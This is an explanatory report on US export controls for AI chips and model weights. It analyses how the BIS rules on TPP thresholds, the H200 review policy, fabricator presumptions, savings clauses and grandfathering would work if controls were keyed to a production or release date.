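# Export Controls on AI Chips and Models Keyed to Production or Release Date: Can They Be Enforced?

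## What it means to key an export control to a date

An export control forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people without the government's permission. Since October 2022 the United States has had controls specifically for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, which sort chips mainly by how fast they compute. A rule can also sort by date. It might exempt every chip made before 2025, or every chip whose design was on the market by then, and restrict the rest. One of these rules can allow a chip that the other restricts. Governments could set similar cutoff dates for AI models, which developers finish, release and revise at different times.

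### How the American chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an exporter's first step is to determine whether an item or activity is "subject to the EAR."

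If the item is subject to the EAR, the licence requirement and the licence review policy both matter, and people often confuse them. The licence requirement determines whether the exporter has to ask permission for this item, destination and customer. The licence review policy determines how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will treat the request. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS will normally refuse, while under "case-by-case" review the outcome is open. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 chip, moved certain exports to China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review but kept the licence requirement. An exporter who benefits from a date in a review policy therefore still needs a licence, but is more likely to get one.

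Which chips need a licence depends on entry 3A090 of the US control list. BIS created the entry in October 2022 and rewrote it a year later. Its central measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

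MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication. An exporter adds up the result over all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip supports several bit lengths, takes the highest total. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

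The top tier of 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their "performance density", TPP divided by the area of advanced silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 reaches that density if it has about 270 square millimetres of advanced silicon or less, so the second test covers smaller chips that are fast for their size. A lower tier covers some slower chips designed or marketed for data centres.

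A November 2026 rule uses 12 million TPP as a limit for data centres, which TechCrunch put at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That works out at roughly 16,000 TPP per chip, which puts the H200 at more than three times the threshold.

The TPP formula does not include a date. BIS assumes the highest speed the manufacturer advertises for the design, so every H200 has the same TPP, whether it was made in 2024 or 2026.

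Most of these chips are made outside the United States, and American rules reach them through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that an item made wholly abroad, with no American parts, can still fall under US control because its maker used American technology, software or equipment. The November 2026 rule left the version for advanced chips in place worldwide. Under that version, the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes, a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR stays subject after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server. Foreign production complicates a date rule, because companies outside the country that wrote the rule will hold much of the evidence of when a chip was made.

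### The dates in the life of a chip and of a model

A chip goes through several stages, each with its own date. The designer finishes the layout and sends it to a fabricator, the company that makes the wafers. Fabrication takes months. A packager then turns the dies cut from the wafers into components, often adding stacks of high bandwidth memory, and another factory mounts the packages on boards and the boards in servers. At some point the designer makes its first commercial sale. After that, individual units cross borders, sometimes more than once.

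These steps can happen far apart and at different companies. In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worried that a customer could order a die with apparently modest performance from one company and have another build it into a package that exceeds the 3A090 thresholds. BIS was concerned with speed, but the separation also matters for date-based controls. A fabricator could finish a wafer in December and a packager could seal the die in February. If the cutoff date is January 1, the rule must specify which step counts to determine whether the chip is old or new.

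The date of export is also ambiguous, because the EAR covers exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, each of which has its own date. Since November 2026, a licensing duty can arise without a new shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires the owner, operator or other party making the transfer to get a licence when a data centre abroad starts using chips it already holds to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

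An AI model also has several dates. After training ends, the developer may use the model internally for weeks or months. Customers may then get access through an app or a programming interface, while the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay on the developer's servers. Some developers publish the weights, either immediately or later, and some never do. Developers also release updates, often under the same product name. These dates can be months apart. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and it released the model publicly in March 2023.

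Production date is a fairly natural basis for controlling hardware, but it fits models badly. A copy of a weights file made in 2026 contains the same numbers the developer produced in 2024, so the copy's date doesn't show when the model was made. A rule would have to use the end of training, which outsiders do not see, or some form of release, which they usually do. US law currently offers little guidance on which to use. The November 2026 rule removed the control list's entry for model weights, 4E091, which was part of a framework BIS had never enforced.

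### One chip, two answers

Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023, began shipping it in 2024, and still had it as a current product two years later. The January 2026 rule names the H200 as an example of the chips that qualify for case-by-case review. In that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to certify that making such chips for China will not divert factory capacity from American customers. This condition would be pointless if it covered only H200s that had already been made, so the bureau evidently expected more chips to be manufactured to the old design.

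Suppose, then, that a government treats chips more loosely if they predate January 1, 2025. The outcome depends on what has to predate it.

| Chip | If the release date counts | If the production date counts |
|---|---|---|
| H200 made in 2024 | Looser treatment | Looser treatment |
| H200 made in 2026 | Looser treatment | Stricter treatment |
| New design, made in late 2024 and first sold in 2025 | Stricter treatment | Looser treatment |

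In the middle row, a release-date rule lets through a chip that had not yet been made on the cutoff date. In the last row, the manufacturer built up stock before launch, so a production-date rule lets through a design that nobody could buy on the cutoff date.

The choice between production date and release date also affects how many chips buyers can get. A production-date rule with a past cutoff allows only chips that already exist, and that stock can only shrink. A release-date rule limits buyers to designs released before the cutoff, but factories can keep making those designs as long as customers want them. Even with the same cutoff date, these would be very different policies to a government worried about a rival's total computing power.

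### Four uses of a date

Export rules contain many dates, most of which have nothing to do with the product's age, so it helps to identify what each date applies to.

A product cutoff, the kind just described, depends on when a design went on sale or when a unit was made, and it applies to the item from then on. The summary of the January 2026 rule includes such a cutoff, which requires the chip to have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule.

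A cutoff based on shipment depends on where the goods were on a given day, regardless of their age. American rules usually include one in a savings clause, which lets shipments already under way finish on the old terms. Under the 2025 rule, goods aboard a carrier on January 31, 2025 had until March 3 to arrive. The November 2026 rule allows 30 days from publication, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A new chip that was aboard in time qualifies even if an older one still in the warehouse does not. The windows are short to limit stockpiling. When companies asked for longer notice after the October 2022 controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to build up supplies.

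A control can also use a threshold that changes by year. Fabricators and packagers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and one way to show it is to attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high bandwidth memory, the 2025 rule raises that limit to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for exports completed in 2029 or later. (The wording omits 2028.) For a chip with 33 billion transistors and no such memory, the transistor count cannot rebut the presumption if the export is completed in December 2026, but it can a month later, provided the packaging and the designer meet the rule's other conditions. The chip's production date does not matter, because the limit depends on when the export is completed.

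Finally, a date can be a deadline for a company's status. A datasheet from an "authorized" chip designer also rebuts the presumption. Until a set date, a designer could hold that status if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or certain other places and agreed to have information reported to BIS. After that date, it must also have applied for full approval, and the status lapses 180 days after the application. BIS first set the date at April 13, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to December 31 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. Similarly, data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, 2026 (until February 17, 2027) to get a licence if they wish to continue.

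The last three are comparatively easy to check, because carriers record what they loaded and when, and BIS knows when it received an application. A cutoff based on the product's own date is harder to check, because someone has to establish that date, perhaps years later, from the chip or its paperwork.

### Why governments want date lines

For a long time, American export policy resembled a control keyed to a date. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) says that Washington blocked exports to China that were meant or likely to serve military purposes, or that would erode the American advantage in cutting-edge commercial technology with possible military uses. It allowed exports of technology well behind the frontier. Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, called this a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead.

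Sullivan raised this approach in order to abandon it in a speech on September 16, 2022, at a technology summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project (Rhodium Group, *Running Target*). For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in Mondaq 2022). BIS issued new export controls, including 3A090, three weeks later.

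The two policies call for different kinds of rule. A government that wants to stay two generations ahead can write that goal almost directly into a rule based on release date, by allowing anything that has been on sale for, say, three years. The cutoff date then moves forward with the calendar, and the permitted technology improves as the frontier does, without officials having to rewrite the rule. A fixed performance threshold has the opposite effect. A TPP limit of 4,800 stays the same while new chips get faster, so the gap between what is allowed and what exists keeps widening, which was the aim of Sullivan's policy. A cutoff date that never moves has much the same effect. The kind of date that suits a sliding-scale policy is therefore a rolling release date. A production date suits it poorly because a factory can make an old design at any time.

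Another motive for keying a control to a date is simplicity. A criterion such as "made before 2025" requires no calculation, at least in theory. One commenter on the October 2022 controls complained that only a few specialists in both semiconductors and the EAR could fully understand them. BIS disagreed but still simplified the calculations in 3A090.

The January 2026 rule partly returned to the sliding scale. It opened a path for exporting the H200 and less powerful chips to China, while faster chips stayed under a presumption of denial. But its operative text defines the eligible chips by a TPP below 21,000 and a ceiling on memory bandwidth.

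No US rule in force in early December 2026 appears to control AI chips by date of fabrication. The definition of a controlled chip in 3A090 does not include a date. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's overview dated December 1, describes controls that depend on the chip's destination, the data centre's customers and the status of the chip's designer, but none that depends on when the wafer was made. The closest thing to an age test is the presumption for fabricators and packagers, which applies to logic chips made on the "16/14 nanometer node" or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors. The presumption depends on the manufacturing process, so it covers a ten-year-old 14-nanometre chip but not a chip made last week on an older planar production line.

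## Dates in current US chip rules

The January 2026 rule on the H200 comes closest to controlling AI chips by release date. It followed President Trump's December 8, 2025 announcement that the United States would allow H200 sales to China (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule's cutoff date appears only in the summary, not in the regulation itself.

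### The missing date in the H200 rule

A rule published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, has a preamble that explains the agency's reasons and an amending text that changes the Code of Federal Regulations. Only the amending text binds exporters. A preamble can help a court interpret an unclear provision, but it does not normally add a condition that the provision lacks.

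In the preamble's summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires chips to have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published on January 15, 2026. A design launched that February would not qualify.

The amending text does not require a chip to have been on sale on January 15, 2026. Section 742.6 offers case-by-case review for exports to end users in China or Macau if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The applicant must also supply the certifications listed in the nine items of a new paragraph (dd) of the application requirements. Item (i) covers the chip's specifications and its American shipments, item (ii) American supply and factory capacity, and item (iii) a cap on the quantity exported. Items (iv) to (viii) cover military end uses, customer screening, remote users, cloud services and physical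 security. Item (ix) covers a laboratory test. None of the nine items mentions the January 15 date.

Suppose a company launches a chip in the United States in June 2026 with a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. According to the summary, the chip falls outside the new policy, so BIS would presumptively deny a licence. Under the amending text, however, the chip could get case-by-case review once the company has some US sales to report.

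This matters most after the export, when BIS would have little basis for penalizing an applicant who left out the June launch date. No certification covers that date, so leaving it out doesn't make any certification false. Before the export, a licensing officer could still refuse the application because the chip came out too late. BIS expected the policy to bring in only about 100 more licence applications a year, and launch dates are usually public, so officers could check the date in every application.

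The performance limits achieve most of what the missing date might have, because BIS set them just above two products already on the market. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. Nvidia's faster B200, at roughly 36,000 and 8,000, was also on sale in the United States by January 2026. A cutoff date alone would have allowed the B200, which the TPP limit excludes. A date would matter only for designs that are slower than the limits and newer than the rule, such as a chip designed specially for China.

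### The 50 percent cap as a release test

Item (iii) catches many of those chips by another route. The applicant must show that exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. BIS measures both sides in aggregate TPP, and the American count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application:

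limit for China and Macau = 0.5 × TPP per chip × chips shipped to US customers for use in the US since launch

Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so the limit allows one chip for China for every two shipped to American customers. The table applies this limit to four cases with invented sales figures.

| Product | US shipments since launch | Aggregate TPP in the US | Limit for China and Macau |
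|---|---|---|---|
| H200, at about 16,000 TPP | 800,000 chips | 12.8 billion | 6.4 billion, or 400,000 chips |
| China-only variant, at 12,000 TPP | None | 0 | 0 |
| The same variant after a small US launch | 10,000 chips | 120 million | 60 million, or 5,000 chips |
| New design launched in June 2026, at 18,000 TPP | 50,000 chips | 900 million | 450 million, or 25,000 chips |

The China-only variant gets no allowance because the cap is half of a product's US shipments, and this variant has none. Nvidia has built such chips before, including the H20, which it designed for the Chinese market to fit under earlier thresholds. To send 100,000 units of such a variant to China under the cap, a company would first have to ship 200,000 to US customers. The cap thus works as a release test, because a product must be released in the US before any of it can go to China under this policy.

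The test has no fixed cutoff date, though. The last row of the table describes a chip that the summary would exclude but the cap would allow, in a quantity that grows with its American sales. The cap also doesn't depend on an individual chip's production date. An H200 made in 2027 can go to China under a limit that counts H200s sold in the United States in 2024. If American customers stop buying a product, its limit stops growing but does not shrink, because the count is cumulative.

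The export count should be cumulative too, or the cap would mean little. Suppose a first licence covers 250,000 H200s, and American shipments have reached 900,000 by the next application. The limit is then 450,000, which leaves 200,000 for the second licence. If the export count restarted with each application, the exporter could ask for the full 450,000 this time and again in later applications. The word "aggregate" favours a cumulative count, but the amending text gives an explicit start date only for American shipments.

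To enforce the cap, BIS has to check sales records, which is simpler than finding out when a chip was made. The chip's designer keeps a ledger of how many units it shipped and to whom. But an applicant may be a distributor or a server maker, which would need the designer's totals and might not know what other exporters have sent to China. The ledger's American count may also be too high, because only chips for use in the United States qualify. A chip that an American cloud company buys for a data centre in Europe should not count, even if the invoice has an American address. Every two such chips counted by mistake would allow one more to go to China.

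### Changed specifications and the laboratory test

Companies often revise a chip while keeping its name, so item (i) requires the applicant to report five specifications (TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, in-package memory capacity, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP) and to explain any changes since the model's launch or since earlier shipments. The launch datasheet is therefore useful evidence of what the chip was like at launch, even though the launch date is not a condition.

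Item (iii) identifies the product by the same five specifications, which leaves it unclear whether a modified chip counts as the same product. Suppose a company ships 800,000 units of a chip in the United States, then adds memory, keeps the name and ships another 20,000. If both versions are the same product, the limit for China is 410,000 chips. If the added memory makes the new version a different product, its limit is 10,000. The duty to explain changes "for this model" suggests that a model can change without becoming a new one, while the wording of the cap suggests that a model is defined by its specifications. BIS would have to decide when it reviews the application. Treating the versions as different products fits the purpose of the cap better, because otherwise a company could earn a large allowance with one version and use it for another.

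An independent laboratory then confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in any party to the deal. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

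Every shipment must go through this review, but BIS explains in the preamble that the laboratory may test a representative sample of the chips, which the laboratory itself chooses. This detail is also missing from the amending text, but the omission matters less here because a laboratory can review a shipment without testing each chip in it.

The rule does not require the laboratory to establish the chips' age or record their markings, though a technician could write down the markings with little extra effort. A performance test would not reveal the age, since an H200 from 2024 and one from 2026 should give the same results. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the testing would verify "performance and security", but the amending text describes the laboratory's task only in terms of technical capabilities and functions, and the measures it lists are all about speed and memory.

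Case-by-case review also covers only exports from the United States. Shipments of the same chip to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. Chips packaged in Asia therefore have to enter the United States before they can go to China under this policy. The customs record of that entry shows that the chips existed by a certain date, but not how much earlier they were made.

### Why fabricators and packagers face a presumption

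The H200 rule covers well-known finished products. The January 2025 rule for fabricators and packagers applies at an earlier stage, when a factory may be making a chip for a little-known customer and has only the customer's description to rely on.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried a lighter approach in October 2023, when it told fabricators to treat a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a "red flag" to investigate before shipping. By January 2025 it had concluded that this was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still reach the 3A090 thresholds, and the red flag did not cover them. A customer could also misstate a chip's speed. The fabricator's contract might prohibit it from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to judge even from the file. BIS described the danger as more than hypothetical,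 citing persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

BIS therefore chose two measures that manufacturers can verify. A fabricator knows which manufacturing process it used, and the fabricator and packager can work out the number of transistors in the finished package if they exchange information. For example, a process that fits 110 million transistors into a square millimetre puts about 33 billion on a die of 300 square millimetres. Neither measure indicates how fast the chip runs AI software, but the customer cannot easily lie about either. A production date would have the same advantage at this stage, since a fabricator knows when it processed its wafers. BIS did not use it, presumably because a wafer's age does not affect the chip's speed.

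Along with these measures, the rule presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The exporter needs a licence unless it can rebut this presumption, which covers both the chip's speed and its purpose. At first, this applied worldwide. In a follow-up rule in February 2025, BIS (2025) confirmed that companies had to comply with the worldwide requirement from January 31, 2025.

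JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) and WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) set out three ways to rebut the presumption:

- Designer's attestation: an "approved" or "authorized" chip designer attests that the chip falls below the 3A090 thresholds.
- Fabricator's count: the fabricator packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which for this purpose include China), and verifies the number of transistors.
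- Packager's count: a packager that BIS has approved assembles the chip and verifies the number of transistors.

To be approved, a company must apply to the End-user Review Committee, a government body. BIS publishes lists of approved designers and packagers but, as WilmerHale points out, there is no such list for fabricators. Authorized status is easier to get and depends mainly on where the designer is headquartered.

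### Limits that rise with the year of export

The fabricator's count and the packager's count both depend on the transistor limits that rise for chips without high bandwidth memory.

| Export completed in | Limit with high bandwidth memory | Limit without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion transistors | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion, read literally |
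| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The rising limits are a small exception in a set of rules that otherwise stays fixed, and they allow for ordinary progress. Processors for phones, computers and network equipment gain transistors with each generation, so a fixed limit would catch more and more of them. BIS did not extend the rising limits to chips with high bandwidth memory, presumably because AI accelerators depend on that memory and most consumer chips don't use it.

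The 2028 limit looks like a drafting error. The wording skips that year, so only the general limit of 30 billion transistors applies. A packager could rely on the transistor limit to export a chip with 33 billion transistors in December 2027 and again from January 2029, but in 2028 would need a designer's attestation or a licence. This gap has no obvious security purpose. BIS may have meant the 2027 limit to last until the 2029 limit took effect, but a cautious exporter would plan on 30 billion.

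Because the limits depend on the date of export, disputes about dates are likely only for shipments around New Year. If a shipment left the packager on December 30, 2027 and arrived on January 3, 2028, the two sides could disagree about when the export was "completed". A company with a stock of 33-billion-transistor chips would also have good reason to ship them all before the end of 2027.

### The deadline for chip designers

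On April 7, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the deadline for authorized designers to apply for full approval from April 13 to December 31. It expected the extension to result in about 20 more approved designers.

A designer that applies on the last day, December 31, 2026, would keep authorized status for 180 days, until June 29, 2027. The end date is less clear for earlier applicants. If the period starts with the application, a company that applied on October 1, 2026 would lose the status at the end of March 2027. But the April notice says that applications must arrive by December 31, "after which time" applicants may count as authorized for 180 days, which could mean that the period starts at the deadline for everyone.

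BIS's April amendment only replaced one date with another in two paragraphs of the note to 3A090, and did not change the 2028 gap. It took effect without a public comment period because the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind these rules, lets BIS make such changes directly. BIS can therefore easily move a date in an export rule. Companies that waited instead of hurrying to meet the April deadline lost nothing, because the amendment gave them eight more months.

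### What the November 2026 rule changed

The November 2026 rule, best known for its controls on remote access to chips, also makes the presumption harder to rebut. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its summary that it is reducing the number of ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced chips already need a licence. These places are the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS restricts for security reasons, and Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule added because of the risk of diversion.

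According to the National Law Review (2026), the rule removes two of the three ways these designers could rebut the presumption. They can no longer rely on the fabricator's count or the packager's count, and generally have to be approved or authorized themselves. The change applies if either the designer or its ultimate parent company is in one of the listed places, such as Singapore. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes the change as depending on the designer's location and its parent's headquarters.

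A fabricator can no longer use the transistor limits to rebut the presumption for a chip from one of these designers. For example, a package with 20 billion transistors is well below every limit in the table, but a fabricator in Taiwan that makes it for an independent Malaysian designer cannot rebut the presumption by counting transistors. The increase in the limit to 35 billion in 2027 will not change this. BIS now in effect tests the company instead of the chip, so the year of export no longer makes a difference.

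The limits appear to remain for designers elsewhere. The two counting routes still exist for them and would serve no purpose without a number to count against. Neither the National Law Review nor Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports any change to the 30, 35 and 40 billion figures, or a correction of the gap in 2028. That is good evidence that BIS left the figures alone, though a law firm summarising a long rule could omit a small amendment to a technical note.

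The same reasoning applies to the December 31 deadline. Authorized status clearly survives, because the new provisions depend on it, and neither summary mentions a different date. The status also matters more now, because the November rule adds a worldwide licence requirement for fabricators and packagers that export, reexport or transfer top-tier 3A090 chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight note that companies headquartered outside Taiwan and two groups of mostly allied countries cannot be authorized. This excludes Israeli designers, and the rule disrupts them immediately unless BIS has already approved them.

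This new requirement also closes a gap that the November rule would otherwise have opened. In 2025 the presumption applied worldwide because it relied on a licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework for chip exports that BIS never enforced. The November rule rescinds that framework, and without a replacement, a fabricator could have sent a chip presumed to fall under 3A090 to a country outside the restricted groups without a licence. The new requirement is narrower than the old one because it depends on the designer's status and excludes approved and authorized designers.

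Two changes now fall on January 1, 2027. From that day, a Taiwanese designer with no owner or office in the listed places can no longer rebut the presumption with its attestations unless it has applied for approval by December 31, 2026. The limit for chips without high bandwidth memory also rises from 30 to 35 billion transistors, if the figures stand. If the designer has not applied, a fabricator could then use the transistor count to rebut the presumption for the designer's 33-billion-transistor chip, provided that the fabricator also packages it in a permitted place. The designer's 37-billion-transistor chip could not be cleared this way until 2029, and until then the fabricator would need a licence to export it.

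These changes matter to Korean manufacturers, which make and package chips for designers in other countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews, reports worries about Samsung's contract manufacturing business and the country's packagers. They had used the route for approved packagers to handle orders from third countries quickly. According to the article, Washington narrowed the route to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through paper companies abroad. A transistor count does not prevent that tactic, because even an accurate count does not identify who is behind the order.

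The November rule seems to have left the H200 policy unchanged. Its summary lists four changes (the control on data centres, the five new countries, the presumption, and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule), none of them to the H200 policy. The rule also amends part 748 of the regulations, which contains the H200 certifications, but the removal of the AI Diffusion Rule's authorization for foreign data centres from that part is enough to explain the amendment. If BIS made no other change there, the summary of the January rule still has a cutoff date that the certifications lack, and the 50 percent cap remains the release test in practice.

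## What grandfathering leaves free

When a government tightens an export control, it can grandfather goods already in transit, equipment already running abroad, or designs already on the market, leaving them under the earlier, looser treatment. In recent American chip rules, an exemption for goods in transit lasts about a month. An exemption for installed equipment can last as long as the equipment works, and an exemption for a design can cover chips that haven't been made yet.

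### How a savings clause works

The January 2025 rule for fabricators and packagers has a typical savings clause. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security let a shipment finish on the old terms if it met five conditions:

1. The item could travel without a licence, or under a licence exception, until the new rule ended that. A chip that already needed a licence gained nothing.
2. The goods were aboard a carrier, on their way to a port, on January 31, 2025.
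3. They were moving under an actual order for delivery to a foreign destination.
4. They went on to that same destination.
5. The export was complete by March 3, 2025.

Suppose a packager had four lots of one newly restricted chip on January 31.

| Lot | Position on January 31 | Delivery | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2023, sold to a customer | In the packager's warehouse | February 10 | New |
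| Made in January 2025, sold to a customer | On a lorry to the airport | February 10 | Old |
| Made in January 2025, sold to a customer | On a ship | March 10 | New |
| Made in 2024, no buyer yet | On a plane to a foreign depot | February 2 | New |

An exporter can use ordinary transport documents to prove every fact that determines these results. A waybill or bill of lading shows when the carrier took the goods, the purchase order shows that there was a buyer, and a delivery receipt shows when the journey ended. The chip's age doesn't affect the results, so none of these documents needs to record when it was made, and an inspector can apply the clause without opening a box.

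An exporter could still falsify a document, and backdating a bill of lading is an old trade fraud. But the carrier and the customer keep their own records, and because of the March deadline, a false loading date can only exempt goods that arrive within about a month.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not always match a rule's savings clause to its compliance date. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed new controls on high bandwidth memory (HBM). Exporters had to comply from December 31, 2024, but the savings clause covered goods that were aboard a carrier on January 6, 2025 and arrived by February 3. Read literally, the clause covered memory loaded onto a ship on January 3, three days after the compliance date. BIS probably counted from the rule's publication on December 5, since February 3 is exactly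 60 days later and January 6 is the first working day after 30 days. Other parts of the rule, including one on software licence keys, had no savings clause.

### The transition periods of November 2026

The November 2026 rule on remote access gave exporters much less warning.

| Rule | Made public | Goods had to be aboard on | Delivery had to be complete by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM controls | December 2, 2024 | January 6, 2025 | February 3, 2025 |
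| Fabricators and packagers | January 16, 2025 | January 31, 2025 | March 3, 2025 |
| Remote access | November 16, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | December 19, 2026 |

All three allow about the same time for delivery, 28 to 31 days, but the notice between the announcement and the loading date fell from 35 days to 15 and then to three. The notice period matters more for stockpiling because a company can use it to load goods that would otherwise have stayed in the warehouse. With three days' notice, it can ship little beyond what it has already packed.

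Data centres already serving Chinese companies have a separate 90-day period, which ends on February 17, 2027. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to count the 90 days from the rule's publication, not its announcement three days earlier.

The two periods protect different things. For example, a Japanese operator might have rented 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company since 2025, exceeding the rule's limit of 12 million TPP. On November 19, another 200 H200s for the same customer were on a plane and 200 more were in a supplier's warehouse. The operator can keep renting out the installed chips until February 17 while it seeks a licence. The chips on the plane can arrive under the savings clause. The chips in the warehouse need a licence before they leave, if the supplier knows what they are for, because the 90 days cover an existing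 service, not new hardware for it.

The 90-day provision is loosely drafted. The operator must obtain the licence within that time, so by its wording an application still pending on February 17 isn't enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the penalty for missing the deadline only as "future export restrictions", which suggests that the operator would have trouble buying more chips. It is less clear that continuing to run the old ones would be illegal. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. Katten found that the regulation and its preamble conflict over systems that recommend products or content to users. The regulation exempts data centres that supply computing only for such systems, but the preamble requires their operators to have a licence after 90 days.

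### Installed equipment and whole product types

Running a chip is not normally an export, so a control on exports does not stop owners from using chips they have already installed, even without a savings clause. It may, however, restrict what else they can do with them. Since November 2026, for example, transferring H200s within Malaysia has generally required a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent. A Malaysian company that installed H200s in 2025 can keep using them for local customers but may need a licence to sell them to another company in Malaysia.

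The November rule also restricts some changes of use, which BIS treats as a "transfer (in-country)" even if the chips stay in the same rack. A data centre that bought 2,000 H200s for Japanese customers would need a licence to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company, since 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP. Morrison Foerster note that the restriction applies even to an owner that took no part in the original sale.

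For unlicensed sales on or after November 19, 2026, the seller must tell the buyer that a later change to the restricted use needs authorization, according to the National Law Review. Sellers had no such duty before that date. Owners of older chips are therefore less likely to know about the restriction, though it applies equally to them.

A government can also grandfather a whole product type, and a second savings clause in the January 2025 rule comes close to doing this. BIS sometimes imposes a licence requirement on particular companies by notice, and sometimes exempts an item from that requirement. If it had exempted an item in the twelve months before the rule took effect, later exports of that item were also exempt from the rule's new licence requirements. The clause has no closing date, although BIS can end the exemption by taking further action. It also does not limit the quantity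 or require the units to have existed in January 2025.

To apply this clause, an official needs to know which item BIS exempted and whether the goods are that item. The date of the exemption is in BIS's own files.

### Why unlawful exports do not become lawful with age

All these exemptions depend on the goods having reached their owner lawfully. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR covers goods that did not. According to Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), it forbids people to sell, buy, finance, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR when they know of a violation connected with it. The law firm Freshfields says it is enough to know, or have reason to know, that a violation has occurred, will occur or is intended.

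The prohibition does not expire as the goods age. If a smuggler took a chip to China in 2023, a dealer who knows this and resells it in 2026 commits a new violation, because the resale is itself prohibited.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the prohibition to Chinese AI chips in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, published on May 13, 2025. BIS warned that Chinese chips that meet the 3A090 thresholds, including certain Huawei Ascend models, were likely developed or produced in violation of US export controls. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and presumes that the prohibition applies to them. The list is not exhaustive. Possible penalties include imprisonment, fines and the loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade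 law firm.

The guidance is based on how the chips were produced, so an early Ascend 910B is no safer to buy than a recent one. Before May 2025, a foreign company might plausibly have said that it did not know how Huawei had obtained its chips. BIS's public notice that month made this harder to claim. The guidance creates only a presumption, however, so a chip would be cleared if BIS had authorized its production.

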